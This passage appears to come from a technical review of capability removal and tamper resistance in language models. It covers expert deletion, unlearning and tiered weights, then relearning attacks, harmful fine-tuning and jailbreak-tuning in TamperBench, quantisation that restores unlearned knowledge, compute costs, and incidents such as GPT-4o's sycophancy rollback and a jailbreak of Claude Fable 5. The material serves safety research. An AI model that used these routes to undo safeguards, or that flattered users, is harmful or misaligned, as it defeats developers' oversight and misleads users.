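Deletion alone left much of the dangerous knowledge in place, and RMU accounts for most of the fall in scores to near-guessing levels. But the choice of experts mattered. When the researchers deleted the same number of randomly chosen old experts from Intern-S2, its score hardly changed.

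The developer can easily reverse the deletion. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent. The developer could therefore publish the reduced model and give vetted researchers the full one. The full model would have to stay on controlled machines, because anyone who obtains it also obtains the dangerous knowledge.

Qwen's MMLU score fell from 82.4 in the original model to 77.2 after deletion, while RMU alone lowered it only to 81.8. Jin and colleagues report that deletion changed the score by less than three points, but they measure from the model with its new experts attached, which had already lost over two points in the earlier steps.

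Most of the loss was in subjects close to the forbidden one. Qwen's accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9 to 66.9 percent, and its accuracy on the rest fell from 81.7 to 79.0. In the version with cybersecurity removed, accuracy on computer science fell from 81.8 to 58.5 percent. Computer science subjects make up only 3 percent of MMLU, so that version's overall score fell by less than two points.

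### Fine-tuning with and without the experts

In the most impressive relearning result for REX, Qwen's score rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent after fine-tuning. The researchers put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The router kept sending biology-related tokens to those experts, so deleting them removed much of what the model had relearned. This is a good test of whether the developer's own post-training would undo the removal before release.

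Someone who downloads the published model doesn't have the removable experts, so the result for fine-tuning without them is more relevant to tampering. In that test, Qwen reached 63.0 percent. Both Qwen and Intern-S2 ended within half a point of their scores before RMU, as if fine-tuning had undone RMU but not the deletion. This is consistent with RMU only suppressing knowledge and deletion removing it, but Gemma 4 doesn't fit the pattern because it ended well below its score before RMU.

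REX still did better than RMU alone in this test, and on biology it also beat every usable method among the nine Jin and colleagues compared it with. Cybersecurity knowledge recovered less, reaching about 36 percent in all three models. But the fine-tuning data contained no biology, and an attacker would choose data that did. Without a test on the forbidden material and an oracle for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the knowledge REX really removes.

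### Combining restrictions on a hosted model

REX yields a full model and a reduced one, which is too coarse for a service whose users need different combinations of abilities. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) let a server use one set of weights while applying a different restriction to each user. They assume that users can only send prompts, because the restrictions don't survive changes to the weights.

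They rewrite each MLP matrix as a product BA, the form that LoRA uses for its adapters. They then train the model to keep working when the server uses only the first few columns of B and the matching rows of A. A user's profile sets how many columns and rows the server uses for each matrix. The 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 has 84 such matrices with ten settings each, so there are 10⁸⁴ possible profiles, and an automated search measures only a shortlist of them. If two restrictions apply to the same user, the server uses the lower setting for each matrix.

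The security of profiles roughly adds up when the server combines them in this way. Using less of a single matrix raised accuracy on a forbidden subject in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. But on questions held back from the search, accuracy on a forbidden subject was on average about two to three points lower under a combined profile than under the single one, and no combination raised it by more than 2.4 points.

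The effect of combining profiles on usefulness is harder to predict. Suppose the right answer to a harmless question beats the best wrong answer by a margin of 1.0, and each of two profiles reduces this margin by 0.6. Under either profile alone, the margin is 0.4 and the model still answers correctly, but under both together it is −0.2 and the model answers incorrectly. In principle, two profiles that each do no measurable harm could together make the model fail every question in the retain set. In one measured case, the model missed only 3 of the 92 questions under the combined profiles that it had answered correctly under each profile alone. Even so, a provider has to test every combination it gives to a user, and the same should apply to combinations of Locket's adapters.

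The restrictions themselves were weak. On the held-back questions, suppression of biology and chemistry was at most half as strong as it had appeared during the search. Every cybersecurity profile raised perplexity by more than the researchers' limit of 10 percent. The best one exceeded the limit slightly and had no suppressive effect on the held-back questions.

### Designs that need training in advance

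A developer can apply SecNeuron to a finished model without training it. REX and capability gating also start from a finished model but train it further, and REX needs a model with experts. Other designs have to be part of pre-training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes one that uses a modular architecture to control access to what a model learns. Jin and colleagues point out that it requires training from scratch.

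*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiered language models. Anyone can download the complete weights and run them as an ordinary model. A secret key lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP neurons to swap between layers, covering about 5 percent of the weights. Making these swaps turns the same weights into a second model with extra abilities. For a model with 650 million weights, the key takes up about 13 kilobytes.

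The model has to learn to work in both arrangements. During pre-training, the swappable weights learn only from the private arrangement, while the other weights learn from both. The public model therefore learns to rely little on the swappable weights. The developer then fine-tunes those weights on private data in the private arrangement, with a KL penalty that keeps the public model's predictions as they were. Training the private arrangement on every twentieth step adds about 5 percent to the computation for pre-training.

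In tests on models with up to 650 million weights, the private model learned Spanish and how to follow instructions, while the public model did neither. A smaller version memorised 400 invented biographies, and the public model could recall none of them.

El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the smaller model by fine-tuning its public version on half of the biographies. Even after 100 passes, it could recall none of the other half and did no better than a model that had never been trained on any of them. Applying part of the key did not help either unless the attacker had more than 90 percent of it.

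These results are encouraging, but invented biographies are an easy case for the defence because one person's salary and hobbies reveal nothing about another's. The parts of a dangerous skill are much more closely related, so learning half of one could help a great deal with the rest. The researchers also found that the swappable weights are partly recognisable by their size, and they offer no cryptographic proof of security.

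A tiered design can't limit misuse of an existing model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5 percent of the weights in a finished 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 50.8 percent. Even in a new model, the design protects only what the developer teaches in the private stage, and the public version keeps any dangerous ability it learns from the pre-training text. A leaked key would also unlock every copy already downloaded, and the developer couldn't change the key for those copies.

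## How much retraining undoes each change

An attacker who can't bypass a restriction may still be able to retrain the model until the restricted ability returns. Researchers have run relearning tests on some pruned, distilled and edited models, but each test used different models, data and amounts of training, so it is hard to say which kind of change lasts longest. A few larger studies run the same attacks on many defences, and their results are mostly discouraging for changes made after pre-training.

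### Designing a relearning test

The result of a relearning test depends heavily on how researchers set up the fine-tuning.

The harshest tests retrain the model on the forbidden subject itself, since a determined attacker would do the same. The evaluation has to use material that was not in the retraining data, or the model could score well by memorising. *DETER*, for example, describes fine-tuning models on one part of a collection of medical papers and testing them on another.

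Once a developer releases the weights, the defence is fixed, and an attacker can study the model and keep training it for as long as seems worthwhile. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring a defence repeatedly as an attack continues. It also recommends tracking the model's general ability, because a ruined model is of little use to the attacker.

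The wrong learning rate also makes a defence look stronger than it is. If the rate is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, training can wreck the model. *DETER* tried a range of rates on each model and kept the one that reached the target fastest. It also checked that the rates just above and below that one did worse, a sign that the search had covered the right range.

A defence is only as good as its worst result over all these attempts, because an attacker can discard the failed ones. If five attempts restore 5, 8, 10, 12 and 70 percent of an ability, the average is 21 percent, but the attacker will use the model with 70 percent restored.

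The test also needs other models for comparison. Attacking the undefended model in the same way shows whether the defence made any difference. Training an oracle, a model that never had the ability, shows how much of the recovery is ordinary learning. If a changed model regains an ability after 2 million tokens, that is a good result if the oracle needs 2.2 million and a poor one if it needs 40 million.

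### Short attacks make defences look strong

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps fine-tuning the model. They applied six defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each, then fine-tuned every model on harmful answers at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness 21 times during each run with StrongREJECT, the classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1.

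Retraining made the defended models more harmful in all 72 runs, raising their harmfulness scores by an average of 0.37. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to the final score. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that such defences fail because each assumes a limited attacker. Booster, for instance, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that this step has little effect. Nothing in this training maintains the protection once an attacker has moved the weights further than that one step.

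One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. But VAA had already cut Zephyr's general ability from 0.66 to 0.43. VAA failed on Qwen3, where harmfulness rose to 0.36 and then fell to 0.24 as the attack damaged the model, cutting its general ability from 0.46 to 0.26. A test that recorded only the final harmfulness would have missed both the peak and the damage. Each result comes from a single run, and VAA might still fail on Zephyr in a repeat run or under a longer attack.

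Hossain and colleagues give the clearest example of how a weak test can make a defence look almost completely successful. They attacked the same defences at two strengths. The weaker attack used at most 64 training steps, and only 2 percent of its examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned Booster's settings against this attack, Booster reduced Qwen3's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended version they tried scored at least 0.82.

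Papers often seem to overstate how much retraining their defences can withstand. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to give every defence the same demanding test. Their main experiments covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. Other researchers had already added defences to five of these models, all versions of Llama 3.

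They used nine attacks of four broad types:

- Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as a company might when adapting it to a new job.
- Three fine-tune it on harmful examples, by changing all the weights, by training an adapter, or by using several languages.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt.
- One leaves the weights alone and disturbs the model's internal vectors while it runs.

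For each attack on each model, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10 percent. A model that started at 45 percent had to keep at least 40.5 percent. Without this limit, one attack on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 reduced its score from 59 to 18 percent. A model damaged this much may be of little use even if it agrees to every harmful request.

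Every model had at least one attack that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74. A form of jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective, averaging 0.84, but the other harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged 0.76 to 0.82. A defence that blocked only the strongest attack would therefore achieve little. Larger models were no more resistant. In a smaller set of experiments, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

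Only two of the five defended versions of Llama 3 showed even partial improvement. CRL, which trains the model to process harmful and harmless requests differently, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Under malicious attacks, its average was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's.

In TamperBench's tests, TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, included tests of 26 attacks on biosecurity safeguards, usually lasting 500 steps. It reported uneven resistance to fine-tuning with adapters and to some unfamiliar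 learning rates. TamperBench measures compliance with harmful requests, so its results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, but they give little reason to rely on TAR.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers. On the chat version of Llama 3 and on Qwen3, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune all left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's. T-Vaccine and CTRL made the Llama models much less useful for legitimate work, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 percent, yet harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

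TamperBench covers only a small part of the comparison between pruning, distillation, adapters and editing. Its defences mostly retrain a model to refuse more reliably. The closest to one of these four methods is circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble the model's internal vectors when it processes harmful text. None of the defences prunes the weights behind a dangerous ability, distils an unlearned teacher into a fresh student, or calculates an edit as DELMAN does. The results are a strong warning about refusal training, but they don't show that pruning, distillation or editing of this kind would fail too. Hossain and colleagues note that their software could also test models that lack dangerous knowledge, but they didn't test any.

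### Models that never learned the material

The best available comparison for a model with dangerous knowledge removed is one whose developer kept that material out of pre-training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained such models with 6.9 billion weights each. They filtered out text related to biological threats, using a list of keywords and, in some versions, a classifier that reviewed part of the flagged text. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

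The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Those methods included circuit breaking, an adapter-based change, on an unfiltered model of the same size. Researchers have rarely compared such a change with a model that had never learned the material.

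O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They suggest that good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to create, and they cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a web search, and more resistance to fine-tuning wouldn't fix this. Circuit breaking helped, but every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work better for limiting what a model knows than for limiting its readiness to comply, since models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make harmful. Targeted pruning showed the opposite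 pattern.

*DETER* combines filtering with training the model against the forbidden subject during pre-training. The researchers used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. This added only about 2 percent to the computation.

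They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted new ones as accurately as a model trained on unfiltered text did. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion weights.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1.0 times |
| Filtering whole documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
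| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The advantage was about 3 times at 113 million weights and grew with model size. But every model reached the target, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the largest model's pre-training data.

The filtered model's 0.10 million tokens is far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from the papers measuring different things. *Deep Ignorance* used questions about biology, whereas the target in *DETER* was predicting the text of medical papers, which depends partly on learning how such papers are written. In the 521-million-weight version, the filtered model reached this target without getting any better at medical questions.

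The "20 times" figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much harder it is to restore useful medical knowledge. On medical questions, the 1-billion-weight suppressed model stayed worse than the filtered one throughout a longer attack of 16 million tokens, but by the end it did about as well as the model trained on individually filtered tokens.

Neither approach can fix a model that has finished pre-training. Filtering has to happen before the model reads the text, and *DETER* depends on alternating suppression with ordinary learning as the model develops. The researchers also applied the same kind of suppression to a finished 521-million-weight model that had undergone filtering. Undoing the change then took only 6 percent more fine-tuning, compared with about 13 times as much when they applied suppression throughout pre-training. A developer who discovers misuse after release would have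 to train a new model to use either approach.

### Reversal by accident

Companies can also undo a safety change by accident when they fine-tune a model for a particular job or quantise it (store the weights at lower precision) to save memory, as they often do.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models' dangerous knowledge did not increase. Ordinary text can disturb whatever was suppressing facts a model already knew, but it can't easily teach the model facts that the text doesn't contain.

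Weight edits can fade in a similar way. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning questions. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 edits that worked before and after fine-tuning. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT designed to interfere less with a model's other knowledge.

| Model and editing method | Before | After training an adapter | After training all weights |
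|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51 | 47 | 10 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93 | 50 | 24 |

Fine-tuning all the weights hardly affected the edits to GPT-J but erased most of those to Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues also found that edits decayed when they fine-tuned only the layers that the edit had not changed. An edit works only while the rest of the network still produces the keys it was designed for, which may explain why changes to other layers can break it.

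*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edits tend to be lost more easily than a model's original knowledge, which stayed fairly stable through several kinds of fine-tuning. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT were among the most fragile. DELMAN is based on MEMIT, so its refusals may fade while the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer the refused requests. But these experiments edited facts, so refusals would need to be tested separately.

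Quantisation can undo a change without any training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), a model that kept 13 percent of the targeted knowledge after unlearning recovered to about 89 percent after quantisation.

*QUAIL* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a limited set of evenly spaced values, and the gap between them is

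Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2ᴺ

where N is the number of bits used to store each weight. If the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8 and N is 4, the gap is 0.1. Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the gap is only 0.00625, and the two weights stay different. If enough weights round back to their old values, the old knowledge returns.

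*KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose results largely held when the model was stored at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit storage made the model somewhat less useful in general.

Rounding should affect the four kinds of change differently. A distilled student that started from random weights has no old values to return to. Pruning a large weight to zero moves it well past the nearest rounding point, so that change should usually survive. A merged adapter or a rank-one edit spreads its effect over millions of weights, and many of the individual changes may be small enough for rounding to erase. These are only predictions, so a developer should repeat its misuse tests on the exact quantised version it plans to serve or publish, and again after any later fine-tuning.

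### Four kinds of change without a common test

No study has run the same relearning test on pruned, distilled, adapted and edited versions of one model. The table shows how much the closest available results differ.

| Change | Model tested | Fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted pruning with B-TAP | Chat models with at least 8 billion weights | 30 harmful examples | Harmful answers partly returned |
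| Unlearning, then distillation | 100 million and 300 million weights | 500 steps on the forbidden ability | Some students relearned almost as slowly as the oracle |
| Circuit breaking with adapters | 6.9 billion weights | Ordinary text from Wikipedia | Suppression quickly lost its effect |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Unrelated reasoning questions | Working edits fell from 93 to 50 percent |

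The rows in this table can't be ranked because the tests differ too much. Retraining on thirty examples is a far weaker attack than retraining for 500 steps, and the edits involved facts, not dangerous abilities. Distillation has the best evidence of removal, but mainly in models far smaller than those in the other rows. The table omits DELMAN and Locket because their tests involved no retraining.

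A fair comparison would start from one model and one forbidden subject, apply each kind of change separately, and subject every version to the same worst-case attack. It would also need a reference model that never learned the subject, which is usually the hardest part because someone has to pre-train it. O'Brien and colleagues have published matching models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, which could provide this reference for biology. Researchers could apply pruning, distillation, adapters and weight editing to the unfiltered model, then measure how much fine-tuning each version needs to regain the missing knowledge, with the filtered model as the reference. These models have had no chat training, however, so the comparison would test knowledge but not refusals.

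## How long each change takes in practice

Computation limits the developer as well as the attacker. Researchers have timed the four kinds of change on different models and machines, so their figures are hard to compare. A rough calculation for a single model gives times for pruning, adapters and distillation that range from seconds to months. These times cover only the computing, and a developer also has to find the misuse, collect examples of it and test the changed model.

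### Operations per weight

A model performs about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, to process one token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this count and assumes that the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per weight per token. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still treats this as the convention.

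The backward pass costs more because it computes two gradients for every matrix, one for the matrix's input and one for its weights. Adapter training leaves the original weights fixed, so it doesn't need their gradients. For a matrix with N rows and N columns and an adapter of rank R, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts these multiplications per token, each paired with an addition:

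full fine-tuning: 3N²

adapter: 2N² + 6NR

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, training a rank-16 adapter takes about 67 percent as many operations per token as full fine-tuning, or roughly four per weight. This reduces total compute only if the adapter also learns as much from each token. In Thinking Machines' experiments, this required adapters on every layer, including the MLPs. Adapters on the attention layers alone learned more slowly.

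Distillation takes about eight operations per weight, six to train the student and two to run a teacher of the same size.

### An illustrative estimate

The following times are an illustration, not measurements. They assume a model with 8 billion weights and one processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for a recent data-centre GPU. The formula is

time = operations per weight per token × weights × tokens ÷ operations per second

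A pruning pass over 128 texts of 2,048 tokens each processes 262,144 tokens. That takes 2 × 8 billion × 262,144 operations, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁵, which the processor finishes in about 10 seconds.

| Change | Tokens | Operations per weight per token | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning pass | 262,144 | 2 | 10 seconds |
| Scoring weights for targeted pruning | 150,000 | 6 | 18 seconds |
| Training an adapter | 10 million | 4 | 13 minutes |
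| Distillation | 100 billion | 8 | 185 days |

The time each change takes depends far more on the number of tokens than on the operations per token. The token count for scoring allows about 180 tokens for each of B-TAP's 824 examples. The count for distillation is close to the 94 billion tokens that NVIDIA used for each Minitron model, but removing an ability could take far more. UNDO's strongest setting used 60 to 80 percent of the computation for full retraining. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would take this processor 34 to 46 years.

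Weight editing doesn't fit the formula well, because the time it takes depends mainly on the number of edits. Small batches would fall between targeted pruning and adapters, based on measured times such as four and a half minutes for ten MEMIT edits.

### What the estimate leaves out

Actual pruning runs take longer. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports times for pruning whole models on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU.

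| Model | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 49 seconds | 5 min 48 s |
| Llama 2, 70B | 7 minutes | 54 min 39 s |

For the smaller model, the formula gives about 9 seconds. Assuming the same amount of text, Wanda took roughly five times as long, probably in part because it has to run each layer twice, once to measure its inputs and again after pruning it. The formula still predicts well how time grows with model size. With ten times as many weights, Wanda took 8.6 times as long and SparseGPT 9.4 times.

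The formula also ignores the work of comparing tokens with each other in the attention heads. This adds about

2 × layers × text length × vector length

operations per token. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the extra work is only about 3 percent for a text of 2,048 tokens, but it doubles the cost of the forward pass at around 61,000 tokens. That could matter if the examples of misuse are long programming sessions. For texts of a given length, the extra share shrinks as models grow, as the formulas in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) show.

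A developer will rarely get the settings right in one run. With B-TAP, the developer has to prune the model again for each combination of settings, then test it on harmful requests and trivia questions. Generating the answers takes longer than the operation count suggests, because the model produces them one token at a time. Adapters may need fewer trial runs. In tests on 14 models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer that knows one can estimate the other.

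If the distillation run were divided perfectly among 1,000 processors, it would finish in about four and a half hours but still use about 4,400 processor-hours. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per processor-hour, that would cost about 13,000 dollars however many processors were used. In practice the cost would be higher, because processors lose time exchanging data. A large company could afford this for an 8-billion-weight model, if it had 1,000 processors free when the incident happened. The same run for a model a hundred times larger would need a hundred times the computation.

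### Finding the misuse and testing the fix

The developer has to notice the misuse before any of this computing can start. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with hosted models, recommends monitoring prompts and answers automatically, testing models in service regularly, and watching user reports and the news. Staff then have to separate real incidents from false alarms. Attackers can make this harder by spacing out their requests so that nobody connects them.

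The developer also needs examples for the forget set, and can take them from real misuse only if it has kept the conversations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires customer data for Claude Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, although the policy has real drawbacks with customers. The developer may not need many examples. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues report that 412 ordinary examples worked better than 128 for deciding which weights to protect, and larger samples brought no meaningful improvement. Choosing the right few hundred is probably the slower job, since B-TAP's worst side effects were on harmless requests that its ordinary examples didn't cover.

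Even with fast serving software, one run of MMLU took Li and colleagues nearly 600 times as long as the estimated time for the pruning pass, and a developer needs to run many other tests too. These tests can still miss rare side effects. If a change makes the model wrongly refuse one in a thousand harmless requests, a test with 500 such requests has only a 39 percent chance of catching the fault. A service that handles a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse about a thousand of them.

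A staged release limits this damage. If the developer first gives the changed model to 1 percent of users, it can expect about ten wrongful refusals on the first day, enough for someone looking for them to notice. Staging the release adds at least a day to the response, and more if the side effects appear only in unusual work.

### What to do while the fix is not ready

O'Brien, Ee and Williams separate containment, which limits the immediate harm, from remediation, which fixes the cause. Their options fall into five groups:

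- User restrictions block particular accounts or limit access to approved ones.
- Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
- Capability restrictions include filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can process, preventing customers from fine-tuning it, and removing a dangerous capability.
- Use restrictions prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing, or replace a general model with narrower ones.
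- Shutdown means withdrawing the model and, in the extreme case, destroying it.

The paper discusses capability removal under remediation, as one option among many. It warns that removal may take time and "significant experimentation and testing", partly to make sure that the repair hasn't caused new problems. The suggested methods are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning from human feedback only steers the model away from dangerous outputs, but would count it as removal if users could no longer get at the ability. The plan leaves out open-weight models, for which most of these restrictions would be unenforceable.

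One of their examples combines containment and remediation. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer restricts the model to only those customers whose safety depends on it. Everyone else gets the previous generation until the developer has closed the loophole or removed the capability. Slow remediation is easier to accept when containment works this well, so the developer has little reason to rush out a barely tested edit.

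Containment can also do harm, because suddenly withdrawing a model may break products that other companies have built on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams advise developers to arrange fallbacks with critical customers in advance. Early withdrawals were simpler because few customers could have come to depend on the models before they were withdrawn. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it made things up.

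### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 gives an idea of how long it takes to put different weights into service, although the fault was excessive flattery, not misuse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the service gives the model, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights.

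On Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The old weights had already been in use, so the delay came entirely from putting them back into service. A newly pruned or edited model would need the same care, plus testing.

The update combined several changes to training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

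Repeated safety edits carry a similar risk, so a developer should test the combined model after each edit and take testers' vague complaints seriously. OpenAI also restored the old version before it had a permanent solution. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, says the company was still testing fixes.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Claude Fable 5 case is closer to misuse. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using either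 model. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic reports that the classifier succeeds in over 99 percent of cases but also more often flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

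The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. It is impossible to tell how much of that time went into building the classifier and how much into talks with the government.

Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks to speed up later decisions. They would rate each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack takes and how easily others could discover the technique. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

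Anthropic's account mentions no change to Fable 5's weights, and none of these accounts describes a developer using pruning, distillation, an adapter or weight editing against misuse. Some developers may have tried one of these methods without disclosing it. But developers have a practical reason to update a classifier first. A change to the weights might alter any answer, whereas after a classifier update, allowed requests still go to the same model, so the developer mainly has to check which requests the classifier blocks.
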